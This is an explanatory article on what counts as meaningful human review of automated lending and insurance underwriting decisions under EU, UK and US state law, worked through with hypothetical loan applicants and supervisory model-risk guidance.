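# Meaningful human review of automated underwriting decisions

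## How automated underwriting works and where a person enters

Underwriting means judging an applicant's risk before a lender grants credit or an insurer grants cover. In automated underwriting, software does some or all of this work and decides, or recommends, acceptance, refusal, a price or other terms. The main reason for automating is volume. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ (2026), in the German legal study *Automated Credit Advice for Retail Customers*, write that banks process thousands of applications a day and that full human review of each could be practically impossible. The DZ BANK Foundation funded the study, so this claim calls for some caution. But a regional court in Bayreuth, which the study cites, said much the same in April 2025. According to the court, banks regularly refuse people with poor scores without checking further because looking at each refusal individually costs too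 much.

Laws in the EU, the UK and several US states treat an automated underwriting decision differently depending on whether a person meaningfully reviewed it. Following one application from start to finish makes it clearer what there is to review.

### One application, step by step

Ms Brandt, a hypothetical applicant, wants a consumer loan. She earns €2,600 a month and pays €650 a month on two existing loans. She has repaid a third loan, which cost €416 a month, but her credit file still lists it as open.

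The system starts from inputs, which are recorded facts about an applicant. Some, such as income, come from the application form and supporting documents. Others come from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing and supplies them to lenders. SCHUFA, the best-known German bureau, keeps records of current accounts, instalment credits, credit cards and unmet payment obligations. Little of this requires a person. In the lending software that Oracle's *Underwriting* guide describes, an application passes some prescreening checks, receives a bureau report and a score, and moves automatically to a queue.

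The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new consumer credit directive, requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and to verify it, where necessary against independent documents. Lenders may not use social networks as a source. Member states have to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Even with a duty to verify, a stale entry can go unnoticed, as it has in Ms Brandt's case.

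The system calculates indicators from the inputs and uses them to predict risk. Her lender uses two indicators. The first is the share of income that goes on debt. Her recorded payments are €650 + €416 = €1,066, which is 41% of her €2,600 income. The second is the number of open loans, which her file lists as three. The single wrong entry therefore affects both indicators.

An indicator can mislead even when every entry is true. *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter in the examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, gives an example from credit cards. Some banks did not report their customers' credit limits to the bureaus. A scoring model might then replace the missing limit with the customer's highest balance to date, which makes the customer appear to be using more of the available credit and lowers the score.

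The score is the single number into which the system combines the indicators. Ms Brandt's lender uses this formula:

Score = 700 − 2 × (debt payments as a percentage of income) − 15 × (number of open loans)

On the recorded data she loses 82 points for her debt payments and 45 for her loans, which leaves 573.

Real scorecards have more terms, though some are just as simple to add up. SCHUFA's new score adds up points from twelve criteria and ranges from 100 to 999. On one criterion, SCHUFA gives 0 points for an open or badly settled instalment loan, 9 for no instalment loan, and 19 for a loan repaid in full. If Ms Brandt's two current loans are instalment loans, she would get 0 on that criterion with or without the wrong entry. Somebody whose only loan was the repaid one would lose 19 points to the same mistake. How much an error harms an applicant depends on the formula and the rest of the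 file, so a reviewer who looks only at the entry can't tell how much it mattered.

The modeller derives the weights from a sample of past cases, which according to the FDIC normally includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The modeller keeps the few characteristics, out of what may be hundreds, that best separate good accounts from bad, and gives points to each possible answer. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have repaid a loan, so modellers make assumptions about them, a step they call reject inference. The FDIC chapter dates from March 2007, and many newer models are much harder to read than a table of points, but SCHUFA's current score still uses such a table.

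The last step is to apply the cut-off, the score below which the system refuses an application or recommends refusal. Ms Brandt's lender has set it at 610. Her score is 37 points below that, so the system refuses her application.

Management, not the model, sets the cut-off at 610 by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the cost of extra bad loans. The FDIC describes moving the cut-off as one of the most common and often the easiest ways to bring losses back to target, so the same application can fail in one quarter and pass in the next. Some banks set a band of scores around the cut-off and send every application inside it to an employee. Others use two scores, each with its own cut-off, and must decide how to handle applicants who pass only one. Sending an application to a person because the system doesn't decide it is called a referral. If Ms Brandt's lender referred every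 score from 560 to 609, somebody would have to open her file, which a plain cut-off doesn't require.

Life and health insurers follow a similar sequence with different data. A life insurer asks about age, smoking, past illness and often family history, and may want a doctor's report or a blood test. Insurers use health data to predict illness or death, whereas lenders predict default, and EU law bars health data from consumer credit assessments. Some countries also restrict how far health insurers may use medical history. An insurer can offer cover at the standard price, charge a higher premium, exclude a named condition, postpone the decision until a treatment has ended, or refuse. Lenders also vary their terms, through interest rates and credit limits. In either case, a person accepted on poor terms may never suspect that there was anything to review.

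### Three places for a person

A reviewer examines an automated result and may confirm, change or reject it. A reviewer's decision that differs from the automated result is an override. Case review means examining the result for one applicant, either before the decision takes effect or after the applicant challenges it. People can also control the system as a whole, which is a different job that requires different evidence.

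Review before a decision takes effect can catch a mistake before it harms the applicant. In its 2025 paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers oversight at this stage the most consequential for that reason. But the referral rule determines which applicants get this review. A dispute over British visas shows why such a rule matters. From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, and officers looked harder at some levels than at others. According to Palmiotto's *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024), the Home Office defended the tool as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It agreed to drop the tool before a court could hear the case. A lender's referral band allocates attention in the same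 way, except that an applicant below the band may get no human attention.

The European Parliament and Council's new directive gives consumers the right to have the assessment explained, to put their own point of view, and to request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The right applies where the assessment "involves" automated processing, so a lender can't avoid it just because an employee took part. The lender must also tell refused applicants about this right. A review could matter a great deal to Ms Brandt, because she can bring proof of repayment that nobody at the lender had when the system refused her. But she has to request the review, and she may not know that her file is wrong.

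Some lenders review refusals without being asked. In the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of statements on mortgage scoring, a vice president of Fifth Third Bank reports that a committee met weekly to review every mortgage refusal to a minority applicant. The collection's introduction warns that second reviews without consistent guidelines can themselves produce unlawful disparities, which remains a concern today.

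System oversight is the human testing, monitoring and control of the system across many decisions. The people doing this use samples, error rates and reports. The FDIC wants someone independent of the model's designers to validate it before and after launch. As a simple check on whether the model works, the FDIC suggests comparing the share of late payers at each score level to see whether it rises with predicted risk. Management should also read the reports on overrides. Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines, as summarised in Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model*, banks should document how they ensure the quality of input data and how they monitor the effect of automated decisions on the loan portfolio. Some of the people overseeing the system may hold stop authority, the recognised power to suspend all or part of it.

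None of them needs to open Ms Brandt's file. They would also have trouble finding her case through repayment figures, because she got no loan and so has no repayments to compare with her score. Wrongful refusals mostly leave no trace in the lender's losses, where wrongful acceptances eventually appear. System oversight might catch the pattern behind her case if the bureau has left many repaid loans listed as open and somebody checks a sample of entries against the original lenders' records.

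### Taking part without reviewing

Many people work on an application without reviewing anything. An employee who correctly copies €2,600 from Ms Brandt's payslip has done necessary work, but no score exists yet, so there is no result to examine. The same is true of more skilled help. Experts whom Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ interviewed said that human advisers find debts that customers overlook, such as small instalment payments or "buy now, pay later" credit. That improves the inputs and may well help the applicant more than a hurried look at the score later, but it doesn't show whether anyone examines what the system does with those inputs.

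The model's designer exercised a lot of judgement in deciding which accounts to sample, which indicators to keep and how many points to deduct for an open loan. These decisions concerned applicants in general, and the designer made most of them before Ms Brandt applied. Such choices can still change an individual's result considerably. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, collected complaints about SCHUFA's new score from people whose ratings had dropped from very good or excellent to "good", "acceptable" or "sufficient", although they said neither their finances nor their payment behaviour had changed. The complaints don't show how common such drops are, but they illustrate how a redesigned formula can lower a person's rating without its designer ever having looked at that person's circumstances.

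Suppose the employee who signs the refusal letter sees only Ms Brandt's name, the score of 573 and the cut-off of 610. He has checked that the score is below the cut-off, but he has not looked at the three loans and could not explain why the score was low. His signature makes the letter look like a human decision, although the outcome would have been the same without his involvement.

Under data protection law, a solely automated decision is one taken without meaningful human involvement, even if a person formally signs it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits such decisions, with exceptions, where they have legal or similarly significant effects. In February 2026, the UK moved to a more permissive regime built on safeguards, as Erskine-Fox describes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The law firm Wiggin reads draft guidance from the UK regulator, the Information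 Commissioner's Office (ICO), as keeping meaningful human involvement as the dividing line. In its draft impact assessment for the guidance, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

A more conscientious employee might open the file, see three loans and heavy payments, and agree with the refusal because the system is usually right. This tendency to accept an automated result without enough scrutiny is called automation bias. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated. The EDPS disclaims any legal interpretation, so its argument concerns how people behave and does not settle how a court would classify the decision. It also notes that the prospect of having to answer for a mistaken override can be enough to discourage employees from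 overriding the system, regardless of how much they trust it.

A reviewer's agreement with the automated result doesn't show whether the review was careful, since a careful reviewer and a careless one will both confirm a correct refusal. They differ in how much the automated result changes the decision they would have made without it. This is hard to observe in a single file because the reviewer has normally seen the score before forming an opinion.

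People who accept this description of the process still disagree about what human review should be. Some think a person should decide every file afresh, with enough knowledge and authority to reach a different answer from the score. Others would have people oversee the whole system instead, arguing that those who test it, monitor it and can stop it will catch errors that nobody can find by reviewing one file at a time. A third group would limit human review to tasks such as correcting wrong facts, because reviewers who are free to override a sound score may make decisions less accurate and less equal.

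## The case for a full human decision on each file

Better records would not settle every complaint about a score. Mr Lindner, a second hypothetical applicant, applies to the same lender as Ms Brandt. He also earns €2,600 a month and pays €1,066 on three loans, so he also scores 573 and misses the cut-off of 610. In his case every entry is true. But he makes the last payment on his €416 loan next month, which will leave him paying €650 a month on two loans, or 25% of his income. The lender's formula does not account for how long a loan has left to run. If he applied again in six weeks, he would score 700 − 50 − 30 = 620, and the lender would accept him.

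The lender could add the remaining term to its formula, and that would help Mr Lindner. But another applicant's debts might come from a divorce that has since been settled, and a third applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. A modeller can't add a variable for every such circumstance. Each may be the most important fact about the borrower it affects, but if it affects one borrower in five hundred, it will appear only about four times in a sample of 1,000 good and 1,000 bad accounts, which is too few to give it a reliable weight.

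### Individual justice

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls what is missing here individual justice, the idea that each case needs to be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it, and distinguishes it from consistency and from fairness or non-discrimination. Mr Lindner's refusal shows why the distinction is useful. He complains that nobody considered his loan. The lender has been consistent, since it refuses everybody who scores 573, and nothing suggests that it has discriminated against him.

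In a related argument about courts, Geddes (2022) contends in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms draw their authority from patterns across a population, whereas the law has historically gained credibility by examining the individual closely. The argument applies only partly to lending, because a judge owes a defendant more than a lender owes a loan applicant.

Binns's definition, taken literally, is also hard to apply to underwriting. The lender wants to know whether Mr Lindner will repay, and nobody can predict that without generalising from other borrowers. An underwriter who approves him because his payments are about to fall is also generalising, by assuming that people with lower payments default less. A more defensible version of the view is that a person can judge which generalisation fits the applicant and can consider reasons the system's designer didn't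 anticipate.

The view also holds that the applicant is owed a judgement by someone able to change the result, because giving reasons to somebody is only worthwhile if that person can act on them. Suppose Mr Lindner phones the lender, and an employee agrees that the refusal makes little sense but has no way to change it. Mr Lindner has had a sympathetic conversation, but his application is where it was before.

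There is also the practical argument that wrongful refusals rarely show up in a lender's repayment figures, so if nobody catches the mistake while Mr Lindner's file is open, probably nobody will. This assumes that reviewers notice such mistakes when they have the chance, which is an empirical question that we can't settle by appealing to individual justice.

### Six tests of human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions but doesn't specify how much human involvement takes a decision outside it. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in joint guidelines, last revised in February 2018 and quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority. Under the guidelines, a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatic profiles without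 any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A decision falls outside Article 22 if the system produces what is in effect a recommendation and a person reviews it and takes account of other factors before deciding.

The AEPD turns this into four conditions. The first is the power to alter the outcome, which it calls competence. The second is preparation and training, and the third is independence and diligence. The fourth is the means to do the job, including a procedure that allows intervention, the necessary information, suitable tools and enough time.

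The Dutch authority published its final guidance in July 2025. According to the accompanying press release, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the guidance gives examples and questions about people, technology and design, process, and governance. An organisation works through the questions when it sets up its reviews. The authority presents the guidance as practical help and education, so a lender can't treat it as a checklist that comes with a guarantee. *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice from Digital Government, gives credit applications as an example of where the guidance applies.

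In the UK the test is now in the statute. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance that the regulator updated on 31 March, lists five things that a human should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can affect the outcome
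- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The ICO describes the list as non-exhaustive and wants the reviewer to apply it to every decision about a person. It rejects occasional spot checks as a substitute because unchecked decisions have had no meaningful human involvement. A lender that examines one refusal in fifty learns something about its system, but under this reading the other forty-nine are still solely automated. The lender should also record how the human took part.

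*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) summarises the three-part test in California's rules. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If nobody meets all three requirements, the system counts as having substantially replaced human decision-making, and the rules apply.

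The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines meaningful human review as review by a person the company has designated, with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. This person considers "relevant, available primary evidence", has training for the review, and "does not default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it. The company doesn't have to reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

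| Test | What the reviewer needs | When the review happens | Effect of meaningful review | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 with the 2018 guidelines | Authority and competence to change the decision; all the relevant data; actual influence on results | Before the final decision | Takes the decision outside Article 22 | Binding regulation, non-binding guidelines |
| Spain's four conditions | Power to alter the outcome; training; independence and diligence; procedure, information, tools and time | Before the decision reaches the individual | Same as above | Regulator's advice |
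| Dutch guidance of July 2025 | Answers to questions on people, technology and design, process, and governance | During the decision process | Same as above | Regulator's advice |
| UK Article 22A with the ICO draft | Ability and authority to change the outcome; training; the relevant data; attention to every decision | Before the decision applies to the person | Takes the decision outside the rules on solely automated decisions | Statute in force since February 2026; draft guidance of 31 March 2026 |
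| California's three-part test | Ability to interpret the output; analysis of it and other relevant information; authority to change the decision | While making the decision | Takes the system outside the automated decision rules | Final regulations, effective 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Authority to approve, modify or override; primary evidence; training; no defaulting to the output; grasp of the principal factors | After an adverse outcome, on request | Meets a duty to the applicant; the decision stays under the act | Statute, effective 1 January 2027; a court order restricts enforcement |

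Every test in the table requires the reviewer to have some power to change the result, though the Dutch press release states this only in general terms. The tests differ more on what the reviewer must look at and what the company gains by arranging the review.

### What the tests ask of an underwriter

**Authority.** The AEPD illustrates its first condition with a prisoner applying for parole, whose report includes an algorithm's prediction that he will reoffend. A prison officer handles the case but can't change the prediction or the judge's decision, so the officer's involvement doesn't count. Many bank employees are in the same position. For Mr Lindner's underwriter to have authority, her approval limit has to cover the loan he wants, and the lender's software has to let her enter an approval for a score of 573. The AEPD specifies that a digital system must allow the person to intervene.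 Colorado's word "modify" is also useful here, because underwriters can do more than approve or refuse. One might offer Mr Lindner a smaller loan, and a life insurer's underwriter might exclude a condition instead of refusing cover.

**Training.** Under the ICO draft, a reviewer needs more than general lending experience and should also understand the system's logic and limitations. For this lender, that means knowing how the formula weighs debt payments and open loans, and that it ignores when a loan ends. An underwriter who knows this knows what to look for in Mr Lindner's file. The AEPD says that disputing an automated diagnosis takes a health professional in the relevant specialty. Similarly, a life insurer whose system raises premiums based on blood tests probably needs a reviewer with medical knowledge, at least for the harder files.

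The tests differ on what information the reviewer should have, which matters a lot for individual justice. The ICO's criterion refers to the data and factors on which the decision was based. On a narrow reading, an underwriter could meet it by looking at Mr Lindner's income, his monthly payments and the number of his loans, and she might never see the end date. California adds any other relevant information. The AEPD wants the reviewer to be able to know about contextual data that the system left out and anything else the reviewer considers necessary for the specific case. Colorado seems to take a similar approach by referring to "primary evidence", which suggests the loan agreement itself rather than a screen that summarises it, although the act doesn't define the phrase.

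The AEPD illustrates the time needed for review with a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. In an eight-hour day, that person would have to read and analyse 10,000 pages in 480 minutes, or about 21 pages a minute. The AEPD concludes that this would generally not be feasible, however competent the person is, and that other duties would make it worse. A credit file is much shorter than 100 pages, but the same calculation works for any workload. An underwriter who has to confirm 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, with no breaks. She could read Mr Lindner's three entries in that time, but she probably couldn't find his loan agreement, read it and write down why she disagreed with the score. None of the six tests sets a minimum number of minutes, though the Dutch authority mentions time pressure as something that can affect the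 outcome.

**Independence.** An underwriter can have all of this and still have good reasons to leave the score alone. The AEPD asks whether pressure from inside or outside the organisation discourages people from disputing results, such as limits on how many decisions a person may dispute or penalties for disputing them. It also suggests that investment in the automated system can discourage people from questioning it. It wants continuous review of the process and, in some cases, more than one supervisor. Under these criteria, a lender that reduces an underwriter's bonus when she overrides the score would have difficulty calling her independent.

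Colorado's regulators went further in draft rules published in August 2026. As Duane Morris (2026) describes the draft, the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who didn't make the original decision and didn't work under the person who did. Management could not steer the reviewer's decision, and the company had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The reviewer also could not use any automated decision-making technology. This last requirement is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, which described one type of review as correcting a malfunction and repeating the decision process. In Ms Brandt's case, the obvious remedy is to delete the stale loan and run the score again.

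Under the ICO draft, a human must be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change it. The ICO, too, says that designing the system or typing in the data isn't enough. It treats a result as the system's decision if the system evaluates personal information to reach it. A credit score is an evaluation of that kind, so a lender's managers don't make the decision by setting the cut-off at 610. The ICO treats simple rules differently. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it takes, the machine that rejects a card is only applying a human decision.

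In practice the lender has to hold back Mr Lindner's refusal until the underwriter has finished. A lender that promises answers in seconds therefore can't keep that promise, at least for applicants whom the system would refuse. The AEPD recognises more generally that a person's formal powers make no difference if the effects arrive too quickly for them to step in.

### Review before a decision and review after a refusal

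A lender can have two different legal reasons for asking an underwriter to look at a file. The first is that meaningful human involvement before a decision takes it outside Article 22, the UK's rules on solely automated decisions and California's rules. The Dutch guidance deals only with this kind of review. The second is that the law gives applicants a way to challenge a refusal by the system. A good review after a refusal helps the applicant, but it doesn't turn the original refusal into a human decision.

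In an example from the ICO, a retail bank's system analyses a customer's spending and repayment history and decides in real time whether to offer a higher credit limit. A person looks at the case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO considers that the decision lacks meaningful human involvement.

The GDPR provides for review after an automated decision. Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision. That proposal concerns when a company may automate, while the 2018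 guidelines and the Spanish and Dutch criteria interpret what counts as human involvement under the earlier wording.

Article 18 of the new consumer credit directive gives a separate right to a review, which doesn't depend on whether the decision was solely automated. Suppose an underwriter spends half an hour on Mr Lindner's file, considers the score among other things and refuses him. Her work may well take the decision outside Article 22, but he can still ask for a review under Article 18. The directive covers only consumer credit, so someone refused life insurance by an automated system has to rely on Article 22 or national law.

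According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), a company that has a person review each output is still covered by Colorado's act if the output materially influences the decision. After an adverse outcome, which can include materially worse terms as well as a refusal, the applicant may ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and may request meaningful human review. The company must explain these rights within thirty days of the decision. The act doesn't require the company to correct a score or a prediction. California gives businesses a choice between letting people opt out of the automated process and offering an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, though Zweifel-Keegan notes some exceptions.

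A supporter of full human decisions will generally want the earlier review, because it reaches people who would never complain and the underwriter doesn't have to admit that a refusal already in effect was wrong. But an underwriter who only reads the files never hears from the applicant, who is often the only one who knows about the divorce or the new job. Ms Brandt could prove that she had repaid her loan if anybody asked her. Individual justice therefore requires more than any of the six tests does. The underwriter would have to contact the applicant before refusing whenever the file leaves a real doubt.

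### What applies to banks and insurers

The UK rules give insurers an extra reason to involve a person, because health data is among the special categories that get the strongest protection under data protection law. Under the ICO draft, an organisation may base a solely automated decision even partly on such data only if the applicant has explicitly consented to the decision, or if the decision is necessary for a contract or is required or authorised by law. If it relies on contract or law, the organisation must also meet a condition of substantial public interest. A life insurer avoids this restriction if an underwriter meaningfully decides each application. The restriction mostly doesn't affect lenders that use only financial data.

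In the US, the exemptions matter almost as much as the tests. California's rules cover lending but not insurance, and only decisions to provide or deny a service. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. California's privacy act also exempts personal information that financial institutions handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes much of what a bank collects for a consumer loan. Many borrowers may therefore be unable to rely on the California test, though it may still be useful as a model. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's act covers various data sets that California's rules exempt.

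Colorado's act has no general exemption for banks, but it lets a lender rely on the refusal notice that federal credit law already requires, provided the notice also contains what the state act requires. The lender then does not have to send a second letter, and the applicant's right to request a review does not change.

The Colorado act lists insurance underwriting among the decisions it covers, which Zweifel-Keegan counts as a difference from California. But a later section deems insurers compliant in the practice of insurance if they are subject to a separate state law on algorithms and unfair discrimination. Most of the act also doesn't apply to entities covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and these include health insurers. The act's definition of meaningful human review is one of the most detailed in any of these laws, but it may therefore not help someone applying for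 life or health insurance in Colorado.

The Colorado Department of Law adopted its rules on 19 November 2026, after revising the August draft in October. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the revision followed more than sixty comments and refined the human review duties, among other things. The August requirements on independence and unassisted review therefore show what the regulators first wanted, but may differ from the adopted text. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the Attorney General still had to issue an opinion on the adopted rules and file them with the Secretary of State, and the rules become final twenty days after publication. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

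Enforcement may take longer. xAI, an AI company now part of SpaceX, sued in April 2026 to block the act's predecessor, claiming, among other things, that the law violated free speech and was unconstitutionally vague (Mondaq, 2026). The US Department of Justice intervened in the case. The Attorney General and xAI then agreed, with the court's approval, to suspend enforcement while the challenge was pending. xAI has 28 days after the new rules are adopted to ask for an injunction, which gives it until 17 December 2026 if the period starts on 19 November. Moore & Van Allen say that the Attorney General can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on such a motion, and that xAI might not file one.

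Even then, only the Attorney General can enforce the disclosure and review duties, and a refused applicant can't sue under the act. Until 2030, a company usually gets sixty days to cure a violation if a cure is possible. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce's submission, quotes the department's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber complains that the plan isn't binding and wants it written into the rules. By contrast, counsel for the privacy group EPIC told the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility.

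### Who gets a person

The obvious objection to deciding every file afresh is the cost. Suppose a bank receives 3,000 applications a day and an underwriter needs 15 minutes for each. That comes to 750 hours of work a day, or about 94 people working eight hours each. If the bank automates acceptances and underwriters decide only the 30% of applications that the system would refuse, it needs about 28 people for 900 files. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a bank could staff a full decision on every refusal, though it might respond by raising prices or making fewer small loans.

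Colorado's legislature granted meaningful human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the adopted rules, the relevant factors include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A company that declines a review on these grounds must support its position with specific evidence. Without this requirement, a lender could employ too few underwriters and then cite the shortage. But the test still weighs the cost of a review against the harm to the applicant, so someone refused a €1,000 loan could be denied a review despite having an excellent reason for one. A supporter of individual justice would find this hard to accept.

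Binns himself warns that applying human judgement unevenly can create inequities in individual justice. If Mr Lindner's lender refers scores from 560 to 609, his score of 573 means an underwriter will read his file and may notice that his loan is about to end. An applicant with a score of 555 and an equally good explanation gets an automatic letter. If the lender widens the band without adding underwriters, each file gets less time. Review on request favours people who know their rights and write persuasive letters. The lender can avoid choosing who gets a human decision only by giving one to everybody, with enough time to read each file, so supporters of this view resist treating a partial version as good enough.

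## The case for overseeing the whole system

Even an underwriter with plenty of time can't see a fault that lies in the formula rather than the file. Suppose Ms Brandt's lender has accepted two borrowers. One has a single loan and spends 32.5% of his income on it, so he scores 700 − 65 − 15 = 620. The other has three small loans that take 17.5% of her income, and she scores 700 − 35 − 45 = 620, so the lender treats them as equally risky. Suppose the lender then looks back at 2,000 borrowers like him and 2,000 like her, and finds that 80 of the single-loan borrowers defaulted but only 40 of those with three loans. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, so the formula probably deducts too much for the number of loans or too little for the payments.

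Nobody could learn this from one application, because every entry in the file is true and the score follows correctly from the entries. An underwriter who remembers fifty borrowers of each type would expect about two defaults among those with one loan and one among those with three, too small a difference to justify distrusting the formula. An applicant with three loans who spends 23% of her income on debt scores 609 and is refused, although people like her probably repay better than many whom the lender accepts. Somebody with the repayment records could find the fault and fix it for all such applicants, including those who would never have complained.

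Discrimination can be hard to see in a single file. If a lender refuses 34% of women and 28% of men with similar finances, each refusal may have a plausible reason, and only comparing the two rates reveals a gap that needs explaining. People who favour system oversight therefore want lenders to assign their most skilled staff to reviewing the whole system, where one correction can change thousands of decisions.

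### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act writes this view into law for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or produce their credit scores, except those for detecting financial fraud. It also includes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date for these systems to 2 December 2027.

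The Act applies only to AI systems, and software that only follows rules people wrote is not one. A lender with a formula as short as Ms Brandt's might argue that the Act doesn't cover its formula. That argument is weaker if software learned the formula's weights from past accounts.

According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be able to do.

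Under point (a), they must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. At Ms Brandt's lender, they would need to know that the formula ignores when a loan ends, and to notice if refusals jumped from 30% to 38% of applications in a week when applicants' incomes had barely changed. The cause might be a bureau that has stopped processing one bank's repayment notices. An underwriter reviewing her own cases would see only a few more refusals than usual.

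Under point (b), overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. The system's provider can help by showing overseers how often the system has been wrong, and for which kinds of applicant.

Under point (c), overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 573 isn't a probability of repayment. Ms Brandt missed the cut-off by 37 points, but an overseer can learn little from that without knowing how default rates change across that range.

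Point (d) requires that overseers be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act therefore provides for both monitoring the system and correcting decisions on individual files. Point (e) requires that overseers also be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. For a lender, a safe halt might mean sending every application to an underwriter.

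All five points describe what people must be able to do, and the Act qualifies them with "as appropriate and proportionate". None requires anyone to look at a particular file, so a lender could satisfy Article 14 in a year when nobody overrode a score.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. DLA Piper notes that deployers control many of the conditions that make oversight effective, such as how much time reviewers have and how management measures their productivity. A bank might buy a scoring system with an excellent override function and then give the oversight job to a junior employee who has two other roles and can't get repayment data from the analysts. The bank would have trouble showing that this employee had the necessary authority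 or support, even though the system's design was fine.

Article 27 also requires lenders and life and health insurers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe the oversight measures, internal governance and complaint handling. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system in operation, but financial institutions satisfy that duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. Much of the oversight in underwriting therefore depends on what financial supervisors expect.

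### How bank supervisors organise the work

US bank supervisors call this work model risk management. Their current guidance is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2026 with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. It replaces SR 11-7, the general guidance from 2011, and SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on models banks use against money laundering.

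A bank normally validates a model before first using it. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and compare its outputs with what later happened. The comparison of 80 defaults with 40 is an example of the second task, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. If a bank has an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use, because changes in products, customers, data or the market can make a model that worked well at first less reliable. The bank may then have to adjust the model, recalibrate it or build a new one.

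The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change" in the model. In the case for full human decisions, the underwriter needs a similar power to approve Mr Lindner despite his score. Here, the experts need to be able to get the formula changed. An analyst who proves that 15 points per loan is too many has not provided effective challenge if the report then sits in a manager's inbox.

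A bank keeps an inventory of its models and records recommendations, responses and exceptions, so that a later validator can tell whether anyone acted on the finding about open loans. If internal audit takes part, it checks whether the other teams' work is rigorous, generally without repeating it. The bank may never see the code of an outside vendor's model, but the Federal Reserve still considers validating and monitoring the model part of sound practice.

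SR 26-2 leaves large gaps in protection for applicants. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. Supervisors expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps, because both are new and changing quickly. It still covers other AI models. A bank that used a language model to summarise loan agreements for its underwriters would have to work out suitable controls under its own risk management policies.

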